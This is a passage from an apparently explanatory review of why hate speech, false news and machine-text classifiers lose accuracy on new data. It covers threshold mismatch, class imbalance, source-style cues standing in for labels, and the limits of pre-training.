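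The thresholds behind the Polish scores in the table aren't fully comparable. The pre-trained model's 49.6 on the new source uses thresholds that the team fitted on half of a set of familiar text. The model scored 95.2 on the other half with those thresholds, but the table's 91.1 comes from a different setting. Using 95.2 would raise the original lead to 8.4 points and lower the share kept from 0.8 to 0.4. This correction is also inexact, because the logistic regression score comes from a different selection of the familiar text.

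The new source is also too imbalanced to support a precise estimate. Of its 520 texts, 505 involve crime and only four are vulgar, yet macro-F1 weights both categories equally. With other thresholds, the 95% confidence interval for the pre-trained model's macro-F1 ran from 49 to 80, so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. The team had also chosen this model based partly on its results on the new source.

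The lead grew on the score that weights every decision equally, but that score is no more reliable here. The pre-trained model scored 77.8 on it with the new source, while a classifier that gave every text only the label "crime" scored 91.0 on a 333-text subset. The Polish results therefore provide very little evidence about whether the lead carries over.

When detectors of machine-written text are tested on new data, the choice of measure can change which classifier comes out ahead. El Attar and colleagues compared Longformer, a pre-trained transformer for long texts, with a linear SVM that used 284 features, such as vocabulary variety and the frequency of different parts of speech. They trained both on ten kinds of text and tested them on four new kinds, with machine text from models not included in the training data. By macro-F1, Longformer led by 7.5 points on the original kinds of text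 but trailed by 10.8 on the new ones. By AUROC, it stayed slightly ahead. Its ranking of the texts held up about as well as the SVM's, but its classification threshold no longer suited the new text. A modest number of labelled examples from the new source could help to correct the threshold.

The SVM in this study is also an unusual baseline because it doesn't use word counts. The fastText classifier, which averages word vectors, is closer to the traditional method. Longformer's lead over fastText shrank from 16.6 points to 9.8 in macro-F1 but grew from 20.9 to 25.8 in AUROC.

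Researchers can reduce the effect of class balance by giving every dataset the same class proportions. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* resampled every dataset to 30% hateful and 70% other text before testing transfer. This removes one cause of the drop in performance, but a user still has to set a threshold that suits the proportion of hateful posts in the real stream.

### Learning the source instead of the category

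In the ISOT dataset, all the true stories come from Reuters, and the false ones come from websites that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Anything typical of Reuters, such as its way of attributing statements, therefore predicts "true". *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* also tested the classifiers on ISOT topics absent from their training data, and the classifiers still ranked stories well. Each source keeps its house style across topics, so only testing on a separately built dataset exposed the problem.

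Iceland's list of the words AdaBoost used includes an even clearer example from a Kaggle dataset, where a rule based on the single word "york" had an error of only 20%. The next word on the list was "breitbart". The classifier was presumably using the names of the *New York Times* and Breitbart in the headlines to identify publishers, which is a poor way to check facts.

Very high scores from word-count classifiers are a warning sign about the dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that two TF-IDF classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 on one English false-news dataset. On another such dataset, WELFake, the better of the two scored 0.950 and the pre-trained XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.986. Scores for sarcasm detection were much lower, at 0.660 to 0.730 for logistic regression and 0.688 to 0.788 for XLM-RoBERTa. Judging whether a story is true should be at least as hard as detecting sarcasm,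 so the near-perfect scores probably come from cues that have little to do with truth.

The same mistake is easy to make with machine-written text, because researchers often take human text from existing websites and generate the machine text themselves. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, assembled 1,882 Russian documents and gave a classifier only the name of each document's source. Its median AUROC was 1.0. The text-based detectors could therefore have used any formatting or phrasing peculiar to a source as a proxy for authorship, though this result doesn't prove that they did. In one case, removing only the emphasis marks changed a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

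El Attar and colleagues' experiments show that such cues can lower a classifier's score on new text. With all 284 features, their SVM scored 83.2 on the old sources and 81.1 on the new ones. With only three measures of vocabulary variety, it scored 78.0 on the old sources and 89.4 on the new ones. Adding the other 281 features therefore raised the score by about five points on the old sources but lowered it by about eight on the new ones.

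Topic words can mislead a classifier in the same way. In a group of tweets with explicitly offensive language, the toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia flagged every abusive tweet, but correctly labeled only 26% of the tweets that annotators considered normal. The group's normal tweets were only 0.1% of all normal tweets, but the error would matter much more in a community where friends swear at each other.

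Pre-training doesn't obviously stop a classifier from relying on a cue that predicts the training labels almost perfectly, as with "sequel" in the earlier example. A more flexible classifier may even learn cues that word counts can't represent. The remedy is labelled data in which both classes come from the same source.

### What a better corpus could repair

Pre-training can most easily fix the failures caused by unfamiliar language. People who post hate speech disguise spellings and use ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code for slurs. In one comparison that Yin and Zubiaga cite, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the toxic Wikipedia comments that classifiers missed and in 43% of the missed tweets. A network could learn the new spellings and how people use the code words by pre-training on recent text from the same platform, especially if the original corpus shares few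 n-grams with the new source.

Matching the pre-training corpus to the subject doesn't guarantee better transfer. Iceland's tests included a version of BERT with extra pre-training on 22.5 million tweets about the coronavirus. It scored 80.3% on COVID-19 news, compared with 75.0% for ordinary BERT, but it is also a larger model. When tested on datasets other than the one it was fine-tuned on, it generally did worse than ELECTRA and XLNet, which had no such pre-training. Extra pre-training on tweets doesn't correct what a model learns about publishers from the labelled headlines.

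A classifier cannot learn from its pre-training corpus that a new team counts insults as hate speech or labels hospital admission as a consequence instead of an event. Researchers can check whether changed labels are the problem by relabeling a few hundred of the new texts under the old guidelines, without looking at the new labels. If the classifier scores well against the labels made under the old guidelines but badly against the new team's labels, the definition has changed. If it scores badly against both, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar language, a misplaced threshold or reliance on a cue from the old source.

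The distinction also affects which remedies can work. *Self-Train, Then Buy* tests several ways of adapting a hate speech classifier without new human labels, such as training BERT further on its own confident predictions. That could help with a new platform's vocabulary, but the predictions follow the old definition of hate speech, so someone who applies a new definition still has to label some examples.
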